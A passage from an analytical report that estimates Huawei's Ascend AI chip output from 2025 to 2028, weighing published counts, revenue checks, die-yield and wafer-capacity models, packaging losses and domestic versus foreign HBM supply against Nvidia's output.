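Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on these counts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts its 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. Divided among 805,000 chips, that is about $9,300 each, well below the price of roughly $16,000 that Blablová and Rahman give for a 910B. At $16,000, the revenue would cover about 470,000 chips, or fewer if the 910C cost more. Adding the 100,000 that Huawei reportedly kept for itself brings the total to about 570,000. Prices may have fallen, and large customers probably get discounts, so 800,000 is still possible, but the revenue suggests that the true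 number is more likely to be lower than higher. The 200,000 figure fits worse, unless the revenue includes complete systems, because it would mean $37,500 per chip, more than Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay for the stronger H200.

### The estimate McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis

McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but three months earlier Patel and colleagues at the firm had published an estimate of 805,000. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is the number of 910Cs that Huawei could make in 2026 using only Chinese memory. They expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce about 2 million memory stacks that year, enough for 250,000 chips at eight stacks each.

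McGuire seems to have applied the 2026 limit to 2025. Memory limited production in 2025 too, but Huawei still had a large stock of Korean HBM, so Patel and colleagues put that year's limit at about 800,000 chips. The 1.5 million dies that McGuire also cites may come from their forecast that SMIC would produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025. If they meant dies for that many complete chips, the total would be nearly 2.5 million dies. McGuire may have been using another SemiAnalysis estimate, but the published one doesn't support the lower count.

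The mistake makes McGuire's assumptions look more cautious than they are. The article describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate and uses it as an aggressive scenario, but SemiAnalysis had already published almost the same number as its main estimate. The mistake barely affects the comparison with Nvidia, since McGuire finds that even 800,000 910Cs would supply only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year.

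### Foreign dies and memory in the 910C

A count of finished Ascend chips doesn't show how many China could have made without foreign parts. Huawei obtained a large stock of logic dies, often called the die bank, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite US export controls. The Chinese company Sophgo officially placed the orders. Blablová and Rahman put the stock at more than 2 million dies, and Patel and colleagues at more than 2.9 million. McGuire gives nearly 3 million, made in 2023 and 2024.

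People sometimes call Ascend dies chips. In a letter to Lutnick, the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote of nearly three million "chips", and Nvidia's report cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million AI chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs if every package worked.

Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and found logic dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and selling it. The finding is therefore consistent with Huawei using old stock and isn't evidence of a new supply.

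The House committee concluded from the teardown that the 910C was not made in China. McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them. A few samples can't establish either claim, and Bloomberg reported only that "at least some" of the processors contained the foreign parts. But the bank of TSMC dies was large enough to supply all of Huawei's 2024 and 2025 production. On SemiAnalysis' counts, Huawei needed about 1.46 million dies for its 2025 chips and between 510,000 and 760,000 for its 2024 chips, depending on how many were 910Cs. That total of 2.0 to 2.2 million would have left at least 700,000 dies to cover packaging failures and later production.

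SMIC could also have supplied all the dies for 2025 if it produced as many as Patel and colleagues expected. They think Huawei used dies from both companies, and that its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those from TSMC. The share of Ascends with Chinese-made logic is therefore unknown. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher quoted by The Wire China, asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if China could make that many chips itself. That is a good reason to doubt SMIC's capacity in 2023 and 2024, when Huawei acquired the dies, but it is weaker evidence about 2026.

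Reliance on foreign suppliers is clearer for memory than for logic dies. Patel and colleagues assumed that the 2025 chips depended mainly on foreign HBM, because CXMT had shipped very little. On their account, Huawei could finish most of the Chinese-designed 910Cs only with imported memory, regardless of who made the logic dies.

### Plans and forecasts for 2026

Bloomberg's sources said in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip in 2026. Those chips would need 1.6 million dies (600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4), the same total the sources gave for the year. The die totals for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in stock and relied on Huawei's own estimates of yield, the share of dies that work.

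The plan had changed by March 2026, when RTHK (2026) reported, citing two insiders, that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of the new 950PR that year, with full-scale shipments starting in the second half. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds, which Epoch AI notes is close to its median estimate. The two figures aren't fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million comes from the reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs.

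The planned number of chips more than doubled, from 700,000 to 1.5 million, but the computing power rose much less, because each 950 provides fewer H100e than a 910C. The older plan came to about 620,000 H100e if the four-die chip was to use dies as fast as the 910C's. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100e for the newer mix, an increase of around 40%.

Huawei's revenue is also consistent with a shift towards cheaper chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it had already received. That is $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, down from about $9,300 in 2025 if Huawei shipped 805,000 that year. But if the 2025 count is too high, the 2026 count could be too high by a similar proportion, and the error would not show up in the revenue figures.

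US officials had used a much larger number. The House committee's letter, citing Bloomberg, says the decision to allow H200 sales took into account estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make more than 5 million that year if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies that China's advanced factories could produce. The White House estimate makes sense as a measure of potential logic die production but is several times too high as a forecast of finished 910Cs.

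Huawei had not announced a unit total for 2026 by early December, and the published figures are still plans and forecasts. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that the company admitted it could not meet demand. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Xu said around the end of that month that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China. His claim is believable, but it is little help in estimating Huawei's volume because China had let in only tens of thousands of licensed H200s.

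### Other Chinese makers

Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI cards shipped in 2025, according to IDC data reported by Khaleej Times. The figures below for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are their reported shares multiplied by the Chinese total of 1.65 million.

| Maker | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 16% |
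| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 5% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 4% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 140,000 | 9% |

Huawei's share of the computing power was probably larger than its share of the cards. If the other makers' 838,000 cards were on average as fast as a 910B, which may overstate their speed, they would supply about 320,000 H100e. Huawei supplied 570,000 by SemiAnalysis' count, so its share would be 64%. This is only an illustration, because the speeds of the cards in IDC's count aren't public.

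A stricter definition gives a much smaller total. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators for cloud data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure. If 800,000 of those were Ascends, all the other makers together would have shipped only 100,000, fewer than IDC counts for Cambricon alone. DIGITIMES must therefore either exclude most of the other companies' cards or put Huawei's high-end output well below 800,000. It expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market in 2026. If that means more than half of Chinese companies' shipments, Huawei would ship more than 1.06 million chips, which is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million.

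Estimates of market share vary just as widely. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that foreign suppliers had 34% of China's AI server market in 2025. In IDC's data, Nvidia and AMD together had 59% of the cards. TrendForce expects the foreign share to fall to 21% in 2026, with 56% going to domestic chip suppliers and 23% to chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves.

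Cambricon has the most ambitious reported target among the smaller makers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, the company hopes to make 500,000 chips that year, more than four times as many as IDC counted for 2025, but it depends on limited foundry capacity and scarce HBM. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, drawing on JP Morgan and SemiAnalysis, projects that Huawei and Cambricon will together make just over a million accelerators domestically in 2026 if all goes well. Cambricon's target and Huawei's reported 1.5 million add up to 2 million. Some of the difference may be Ascends with foreign dies, which a count of domestic production would leave out.

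## Models of logic-die yield and packaging

To estimate how many Ascends China could make from its own silicon, analysts start from factory capacity and work down to finished chips:

chips per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ logic dies per chip × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. A factory can test its dies before packaging and discard the bad ones, so a 910C can use any two good dies, even if they were not adjacent on the wafer. The resulting estimate is the number of chips that the supply of logic dies would allow, and a memory shortage can keep actual output below it.

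### Die size and yield

The standard yield formula assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random:

die yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the average number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area, so D × A is the average number of fatal defects per die. The formula gives the chance that a die has none. Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a design that yields 50% would yield only 25% at twice the area.

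Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, the defect density D is −ln(0.70) ÷ 137, or about 0.0026 defects per mm². An 800 mm² die from the same line would have 2.08 defects on average, so about 12% of such dies would work (e^(−2.08)). The 70% is an assumption, so the 12% illustrates how steeply yield falls with die size but isn't a measured yield for any Ascend chip.

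Large dies usually yield somewhat better than this because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scatter would. Murphy's formula, a common alternative that allows for uneven defect density, gives about 17% for the 800 mm² die if it starts from the same 70%. Manufacturers can also salvage some faulty dies. Tom's Hardware notes in its report on Cambricon that a company may be able to sell dies that miss their targets as lower-power or lesser products.

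### What 20,000 wafers a month could produce

The following example is an illustration, not a published forecast. It takes the defect density from Epoch AI's phone chip and applies it to 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, all used for a single Ascend model. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a 300 mm wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge.

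| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per chip | 2 × 665 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield | 17.7% | 35.3% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14.2 | 50.6 |
| Chips per wafer | 7.1 | 25.3 |
| Chips per year before packaging losses | 1.7 million | 6.1 million |
| Chips per year at 80% packaging yield | 1.4 million | 4.9 million |
| H100e per year at 80% packaging yield | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |

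A wafer produces 3.6 times as many working 950s as 910Cs. The 950's dies are smaller, so 1.8 times as many fit on a wafer, and the share that work is twice as large. Each 950 has less arithmetic performance than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much in total.

Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei shrank the dies. The 950 will probably depend much more than the 910C on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. Splitting the silicon into two 400 mm² dies also increases output, since Huawei would get only about 8 chips from each wafer instead of 25 if it used one 800 mm² die. On these numbers, a smaller die would make sense even on a line running normally, which weakens McGuire's reading of the 950.

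The comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, which is probably wrong. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, its newest version of the 7 nm process, while the Financial Times reported that it made the 910C on the older N+2. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and found 113.4 million transistors per mm², slightly more than on TSMC's comparable N6 process. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to pattern the finest wiring in more steps to reach this density. The extra steps add cost and make alignment errors more likely. A teardown examines chips that work, so it can't show how many failed. But N+3's defect density would have to be almost 80% higher than N+2's before a wafer of 950s supplied less computing power than a wafer of 910Cs.

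### Reported yields

Published yields for Ascend dies range from 5% to 40%. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) found estimates between 5% and 20% and used the midpoint, 12.5%, in the IFP report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* An earlier report put the yield of the 910B at SMIC at 20%. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, doubted that the yield was so low, because making the chip would then be financially unreasonable and the reporter might have misunderstood the source.

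The highest figure comes from the Financial Times in February 2025. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the newspaper's industry sources said the 910C's yield had risen to nearly 40%, the Ascend line was profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. If the line became profitable only at about 40%, Huawei must have been willing to produce at a loss before then, which weakens the argument that a 20% yield is implausible because it would be unprofitable. Adamson and colleagues published eight months after the Financial Times, but the top of their range is half the newspaper's figure.

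The next table shows how much the choice matters. Each row is based on an assumed yield for the 910C's 665 mm² die, and the defect density implied by that yield is applied to the other two designs. The chip counts again assume 20,000 wafers a month and no packaging losses.

| Yield of 665 mm² die | Basis | Yield of 137 mm² phone die | 910Cs per year | 950s per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Adamson and colleagues, low end | 54% | 0.5 million | 2.8 million |
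| 12.5% | Adamson and colleagues, average | 65% | 1.2 million | 4.9 million |
| 17.7% | Epoch AI's illustration | 70% | 1.7 million | 6.1 million |
| 20% | Early report on the 910B | 72% | 1.9 million | 6.5 million |
| 40% | Financial Times | 83% | 3.9 million | 9.9 million |
| 60% | Huawei's reported target | 90% | 5.8 million | 12.7 million |

A fall in defect density that raises the 910C's die yield from 5% to 40% multiplies the number of 910Cs by eight but the number of 950s by only 3.5. Smaller dies therefore make Huawei's output, and estimates of it, less sensitive to SMIC's defect density. Packaging yield has a smaller effect over any plausible range. With the die yield held at 17.7%, output is 1.0 million 910Cs a year at 60% packaging yield, 1.4 million at 80% and 1.6 million at 95%.

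It isn't always clear what a reported yield measures. If the 40% covered both die production and packaging, and a fifth of packages failed, the die yield would have been 50%. Some figures also count dies that miss their frequency or voltage targets as failures. Tom's Hardware uses this definition when it reports that only about one in five of Cambricon's dies is usable. Cambricon also uses SMIC, so this gives some support to the lower Ascend figures, though its dies may differ in size from Ascend dies.

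There is very little public evidence about yields on SMIC's newer 5 nm-class process. A Chinese tipster claimed yields of 60–70%, but another tipster said the claim was made up, and Wccftech, which reported both, was very sceptical of it. Even the older figures lack physical confirmation, because no known teardown had shown that SMIC was making Ascend dies in volume, as Adamson and colleagues point out.

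### SMIC's capacity

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. They think the Ascend line needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, and that SMIC gives it a fairly small share of capacity because phone processors, which are smaller and yield better, are a better business. Ascend's share could rise quickly, since other Chinese phone makers still have access to TSMC and Huawei could make fewer phone chips.

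They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked. They probably meant millions per year. At a 17.7% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply 3.4 million good dies a year.

Their claim that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity could produce over a million dies is easier to defend. At a 17.7% yield, making a million dies a year takes about 5,900 wafers a month, or 10% of a monthly capacity of 60,000. At the Financial Times' figure of 40%, it takes 2,600 wafers a month, or 4% of capacity. At the 12.5% yield that Adamson and colleagues use, it would take 14%.

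The same method gives the yield implied by their estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a constraint. If SMIC's capacity grows evenly from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, it processes about 630,000 wafers that year, enough for 51 million dies. Five million 910Cs need 10 million good dies, or 12.5 million if a fifth of the packages fail, which implies a yield of only 20–25%. They reach a large total by assuming that every advanced wafer goes to Ascends, not by assuming a high yield.

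Adamson and colleagues are much more pessimistic about Chinese production, though much of their capacity data comes from the same SemiAnalysis model, along with private figures from a market research firm. They estimate that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's advanced logic capacity in 2025, after adjusting for transistor density. They then adjust for yield, using 60% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 12.5% for Ascends, which widens the gap by a factor of 4.8, to 170–180 times.

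That multiple depends on Huawei continuing to make large dies on an old process. At the defect density that gives a 12.5% yield for a 665 mm² die, a 400 mm² die yields 29%, so the yield penalty falls from 4.8 to 2.1. Adamson and colleagues also put SMIC's density at 89 million transistors per mm², well below the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured on N+3. With the smaller die and N+3's density, and American capacity held at its 2025 level, the gap would be about 60 times. It would be wider if N+3 has more defects than N+2. Low yield alone doesn't make logic the limit, because even at 12.5%, SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month could still hold enough good dies for 2.7 million 910Cs a year.

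### Evidence from 2026

The wafer count came into doubt in February 2026, when Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cited two people who put the country's current output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers. They said the goal was 100,000 within one to two years, and one mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware reads these as monthly figures and compared them with a SemiAnalysis model in which SMIC approached 50,000 a month in 2025.

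Part of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, while Nikkei Asia's sources described output, and a production line can take a long time to reach full output after its machines are installed. N+3 also uses more capacity per wafer than N+2, because its extra patterning steps take more time on the same machines. But these factors would have to account for more than half of SMIC's estimated capacity, so at least one of the figures is probably far from correct.

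By a rough estimate, Huawei would need 14,400 wafers a month in 2026. It sells tens of millions of phones a year, and 30 million processors the size of the Kirin would take about 7,800 wafers a month at a 70% yield. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take another 4,400, assuming an 80% packaging yield. The 430,000 910Cs need roughly 1.1 million dies. The remaining TSMC stock could supply at least 700,000 of these, and SMIC would need about 2,200 wafers a month to make the rest.

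If SMIC makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month, fewer than 6,000 are left for all Chinese designers other than Huawei. If it makes 60,000, more than 45,000 are left. Reports from the middle of the year fit the lower figure better. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called this capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, and Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. Smaller companies can therefore be short of logic dies even while memory is the limit on Huawei's production.

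*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. The figure is weaker evidence because it covers the whole company, which makes mostly older kinds of chip.

### Factories outside SMIC

Other factories could add to the supply. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), the three plants together could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. According to Oninvest's *China wants to triple output of AI chips in race with US*, the same Financial Times report said SMIC planned to double its own 7 nm output.

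Huawei denied planning to build its own factories, and the plants' ownership was unclear, but Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs them. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The spending is good evidence that Huawei intends to make chips, but getting defects under control at a new plant can take years. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia still described Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China as preparing for advanced production. Among them, PengXinWei was running pilot lines and Dongguan Guangmao was aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm.

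Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, seems to be closer. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, citing Reuters, forecast that it would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to, which should spare Hua Hong some trial and error. With the new design, even a small number of wafers can supply many chips. If "several thousand" means 5,000 and Hua Hong matched the defect density in the example, a full year of production would supply enough logic for 1.5 million 950s, as many chips as Huawei is thought to be making in total in 2026. Hua Hong's early yields will almost certainly be lower than in the example.

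### Packaging losses

A package can fail even after all its parts have passed their tests. Heat can warp it, a connection can miss its pad, or attaching a memory stack can damage the stack. The factory normally can't remove and reuse the parts, so a failure wastes good dies and memory.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, though nobody outside the companies involved seems to have measured the real rate. At 80%, 100 working 910Cs require 125 attempts, which use 250 good dies and 1,000 memory stacks. The 25 failures destroy 50 of those dies and 200 of the stacks. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, each failed 910C contains about $1,900 of memory. Patel and colleagues also assume that Chinese packaging yields are lower than those of TSMC and the other leading firms.

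Raising packaging yield from 80% to 90% would produce 12.5% more finished chips whether logic dies or memory were in short supply, because a failed package wastes both. Better die yield increases output only when logic dies are the scarce part.

Packaging yield also tends to fall as the number of parts rises. A 910C has ten parts, two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If failures come only from attaching parts and each attachment is equally risky, an 80% yield means that each attachment succeeds 97.8% of the time. At that rate, the 950DT, with two logic dies and four stacks, would yield 87%, and a package with four logic dies and eight stacks would yield 77%. Real failures don't follow these assumptions exactly, so the figures are only illustrative.

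Huawei will probably have to build larger chips. It plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package. If Huawei doubled the 950's performance by using four of the same dies, each wafer would make half as many chips, and each failed package would waste twice as many dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a similar strategy, in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity while Huawei combines smaller dies through advanced packaging.

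Stacking logic dies, which Huawei plans to do in its Ascend chips from 2030, is harder still. If a factory bonds two dies without first removing the defective ones, the stack works only if both dies do, so its yield is the square of the yield of a single die. Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-layer stacks of Kirin dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures.

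### When logic or packaging would be the limit

The supply of logic dies could limit Huawei's chip production in 2026 if SMIC's output and yield were both near the bottom of the reported ranges. At the defect density behind the 5% figure, Huawei's 1.07 million 950s would need 9,400 wafers a month, and 30 million phone processors would need 10,100. Together they would use nearly all of the 20,000 wafers in Nikkei Asia's figure, leaving almost nothing for anyone else, and Huawei would have to choose between phones and AI chips. If yields are near the middle of the range or capacity is near Patel and colleagues' estimate, Huawei has more logic dies than it needs.

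Importing or smuggling large amounts of HBM would also move the limit, as would switching more production to the slower memory that Epoch AI thinks is in the 950PR. Huawei could also pair less memory with each unit of arithmetic, which Epoch AI says could shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafers. These changes would have to be large, though. In the example, 20,000 wafers a month provide logic for about 6 million 950s. Building them all as 950DTs would take 24 million HBM stacks, about twelve times what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce in 2026.

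Packaging is less likely to limit volume first. China has large packaging companies with decades of experience, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which Epoch AI counts among the country's strengths. But their experience is mostly with simpler products, and Epoch AI doesn't model their advanced packaging capacity separately. It assumes that memory is the limit through 2028 and treats its estimates of domestic output as upper bounds because packaging or logic could run short first.

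## Models of high-bandwidth memory supply

Most recent estimates of Huawei's output start from memory supply, because China seems able to make far more Ascend logic dies than it can pair with HBM. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei's logic supply would allow 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would need 40 million stacks of HBM. They expected only about 2 million stacks from CXMT, so they forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Memory would still be the limit even if their logic estimate were fifteen times too high.

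The shortage was much milder in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited memory Huawei would have made 1.175 million Ascends that year instead of 805,000, a gain of 46%. They expected the stockpile of foreign HBM that eased the shortage to run out by the end of the year.

CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory capacity, a little over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025. To make HBM, a factory also has to etch vertical holes through each memory die, fill them with copper, thin the dies and stack them eight or twelve high. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its memory wafers, but CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines. US controls cover some of the newest stacking machines, but Patel and colleagues thought this would slow CXMT only a little, because older machines can do the same work more slowly.

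### The foreign stockpile

Samsung sent China 11.4 million HBM stacks, according to Patel and colleagues. It shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, after the US announced its HBM controls but before companies had to comply. Other suppliers bring the total to 13 million, enough for the often-quoted 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

That figure is a ceiling, since it gives every stack to Huawei and allows for no packaging failures. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks of 16 GB, assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that 80% of packages work, and then subtracts what Huawei had already used. It counts 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each (four stacks) and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB (eight stacks), made in late 2024 and 2025:

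Huawei's share: 13 million × 80% = 10.4 million stacks

Already used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 80% = 7.6 million stacks

Left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks × 80% ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in the assumptions change it a lot. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, only 150,000 910Cs would be left, and at 90% there would be 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect. Every extra 910C that Huawei made in 2025 also leaves one fewer for 2026. If it made 653,000 in 2025, as Patel and colleagues estimated, about 240,000 would remain. Nobody outside the companies knows any of these inputs well, so the stockpile could plausibly have supported between about 100,000 and 400,000 chips in 2026.

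Epoch AI then adds smuggled memory. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, of selling restricted HBM to China, and both publish monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats their revenue above its usual level as smuggling, divides it by $15 per gigabyte and again assumes that Huawei gets 80% of the memory. For 2025, this gives enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. Huawei could therefore have saved an equal amount of its stockpile for 2026, which raises that year's total from 280,000 to 430,000. Working backwards from 150,000 chips, which need 24 million GB at an 80% packaging yield, gives excess revenue of about $450 million.

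Inferring smuggling from distributors' revenue is the weakest step in the model. A distributor's revenue can jump for reasons other than smuggling, especially when memory prices are rising, and smugglers who use other companies won't appear in these accounts. Patel and colleagues thought the CoAsia and Faraday trade had stopped by September 2025, because the two companies' revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

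### Where the 880,000 H100e come from

For 2026, Epoch AI matches each source of memory to the chip it fits. The stockpile is mostly HBM2E, an older generation, in 16 GB stacks. These stacks work in the 910C but not in the 950DT, which needs four faster 24 GB stacks. The table converts the resulting mix into computing power, using the ratios from the first section.

| Memory source | Chip | Number | H100e by arithmetic | H100-equivalent by bandwidth |
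|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| Stockpile, including what smuggling saved in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 411,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 287,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

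A third of these chips use foreign HBM and provide 43% of the total computing power, while those with Chinese HBM provide only 14%. The total is just under 4% of Nvidia's expected output, and no more than 6% even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

Patel and colleagues had written that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million chips, but half of them probably contain no HBM. The other 750,000 are below the million, and most of them use imported memory that Patel and colleagues expected to be gone by then.

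The two forecasts for Chinese HBM also differ more than their chip counts do. The older forecast is for 250,000 910Cs with eight stacks each, while Epoch AI's is for 240,000 950DTs with four. At an 80% packaging yield, Epoch AI's chips use 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which it models as a tenth of CXMT's, so CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks in time for the year's chips. That is 30% below the 2 million in the older forecast, and the resulting chips supply about 120,000 H100e instead of 200,000.

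### Chinese HBM alone, 2026 to 2028

With the stockpile nearly gone, Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. The estimate excludes the 950PR and smuggled memory. It starts from SemiAnalysis' forecast of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, adjusted for year-end rates and the five-month lag as in the first section. The third row below illustrates the effect of these two adjustments if capacity grows evenly within each year, starting from zero in January 2025.

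| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafer starts per month at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Year-end rate × 12 | 360,000 | 660,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Wafers in time for that year's chips | 106,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |

The adjustments matter most early in the ramp. In 2026 they reduce usable wafers by a factor of 3.4 in this illustration and by a factor of four in Epoch AI's own model, but by 2028 the factor is only 1.7. Analysts who skip them will therefore overstate Huawei's 2026 output and understate its later growth rate.

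Huawei's share falls because other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, need the same memory. Epoch AI allots them 25% of it in 2026. The Chinese news report *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (观察者网) cites Guohai Securities as saying that Cambricon's new 690 chip has 196 GB of HBM3. A quarter of CXMT's 1.4 million stacks would be enough for about 35,000 of these chips, so Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips of all kinds looks out of reach without a lot of foreign memory.

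On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028 by arithmetic, and from 0.3 million to 2.8 million by bandwidth. Both 2028 figures correspond to slightly under a million Ascend 960DTs, the successor to the 950DT. Nvidia's output meanwhile approaches 100 million H100e, so Huawei's stays at about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic and reaches 3.2% by bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates the gap at more than twentyfold even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

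If yields stayed the same, the wafers in the table would support about 3.4 times as much Huawei output in 2027 as in 2026, or some 820,000 950DTs with 96 GB each. Together they would equal 410,000 H100e, less than the 500,000 that Huawei gets in 2026 using HBM from all sources. Unless yields improve or smuggling increases, Huawei's output of chips with HBM would therefore fall in 2027, a year later than Patel and colleagues predicted.

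### Why the gap closes so slowly

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable memory each company has and the amount of computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per GB ≈ 200 times the compute

2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per GB ≈ 100 times the compute

So a nearly sevenfold improvement in Huawei's relative memory supply only halves the gap, partly because Nvidia's chips get faster and partly because Huawei is putting more memory on each chip. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a report on the roadmap Huawei published in September, lists the 960DT with 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s and 2 PFLOPS at FP8. The same 288 GB would supply three 96 GB 950DTs, with a combined 3 PFLOPS and 12 TB/s. When memory is the scarce part, switching to the 960DT therefore lowers total computing power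 by a third and total memory bandwidth by a fifth. Huawei may still prefer the 960DT, since large models run better on fewer chips with more memory each.

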